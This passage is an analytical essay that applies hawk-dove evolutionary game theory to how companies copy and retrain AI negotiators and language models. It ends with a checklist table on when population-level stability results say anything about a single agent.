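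Evolutionary results apply to AI most plausibly when developers and users keep, copy and retrain the systems that succeed. No system then needs a reason to play the stable mix, because people select systems by choosing which ones to use. *Cooperation Without Adaptation* (2026) models something similar by treating each language model as a strategy in a population. An agent occasionally compares its results with another's and may copy the other's strategy, with a probability of 50% when the two do equally well and 73% when the other is one payoff unit ahead. A company that switches to a model that has worked better for someone else would fit this description.

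Retraining can have a similar effect, because large groups of reinforcement learners also approximate the replicator equation, as *Modelling cultural evolution* (2026) notes. Han and colleagues suggest studying training with human feedback as a form of cultural selection on AI.

Suppose many companies use automated negotiators that either always fight or always yield, and switch to whichever kind has recently earned more. If the negotiators meet at random in a single market with the standard payoffs, about 40% of those in use will end up as Hawks, the kind that always fights. If the cost of an injury doubles, the share should fall to 20%. These predictions are useful for deployment and don't require knowing how the negotiators reason.

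The predictions depend on what counts as success. If a Hawk costs 0.5 more than a Dove to run in each contest, the stable share of Hawks falls from 40% to 30%. Mammadli and colleagues found that larger models tended to earn slightly more in their games, but the relationship reversed once they included running costs. Companies that consider running costs might therefore spread a different strategy from companies that look only at results.

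The structure of the market also matters. If buyers copy other buyers and sellers copy other sellers, the Hawks will probably end up on one side. If only four negotiators compete and their owners judge them against one another, the finite-population formula gives an 80% chance of fighting instead of 40%. Selection also depends on reliable information. In single-round games, Mammadli and colleagues kept finding further differences between models until they had repeated each pairing about 150 times, so a company that tries each model only a few times may often copy the wrong one.

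Companies can also look ahead instead of copying past success. Mammadli and colleagues write that "choosing a model is choosing a strategy", and a company that visibly commits to a model known to fight may lead its rivals to choose models that yield. The companies are then optimizing agents in a hawk-dove game of their own, and we can no longer use the argument from copying to predict what they will do.

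Even where copying does determine which systems are in use, we can't infer from this how a particular system will decide. Suppose the market currently contains 60% Hawks, and two systems both yield in every contest. One always yields. The other calculates that yielding will earn it 0.8 and fighting −0.2. Companies are equally likely to copy either system because their records are the same. If the share of Hawks then falls to 20%, the first keeps yielding and earns 1.6, while the second starts fighting and earns 2.6. Selection based on their records couldn't have distinguished them, but a test against less aggressive opponents would have.

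If Hawks make up 40% of a market, 40% is a reasonable starting estimate of the chance that a system drawn at random from it is a Hawk. The estimate stops being reasonable once someone has tested that system or learned its goal and what it expects of its opponents.

### The checks in one table

The questions below are for anyone who wants to apply an evolutionary stability result to a single agent. Where the answer is no, the last column gives the consequence for the standard example or for the claim.

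| Question | What to look for | What follows if the answer is no |
|---|---|---|
| Does the result describe how each individual behaves, and not only the population as a whole? | Repeated observations of the same individuals | The 40% is a population average. It gives the chance that a randomly chosen member fights, and says nothing about an outsider. |
| Does the agent have a reason to randomize at the stable rate? | An opponent that could exploit a pattern, or a rule the agent has to follow | The agent should fight if it expects less than 40% Hawks and yield if it expects more. |
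| Do all the players adjust as one pool, without knowing their roles? | Separate learners, separate populations, or labels such as owner and intruder | The mix is usually unstable, and one side or role is likely to fight while the other yields. |
| Do the payoffs measure the agent's own goal? | Whether the numbers stand for offspring, sales, lead over rivals or the agent's preferences | Someone has to estimate a new table for each side, and selection may not restore the equilibrium. |
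| Do the players choose without binding themselves or bargaining first? | Contracts, public policies, delays in communication, enforceable offers | The outcome depends on who can commit and when, or on whether they can reach a settlement. |
| Is the agent's choice unrelated to its opponent's? | Shared code, a shared model or similar training | Assortment reduces fighting in a population. For one agent, the answer depends on the decision theory it uses. |
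| Does the opponent treat all players alike, without responding to this agent in particular? | Records of past play, readable source code, repeated contact with a learner | The forecast has to include how the opponent will respond to the agent. |
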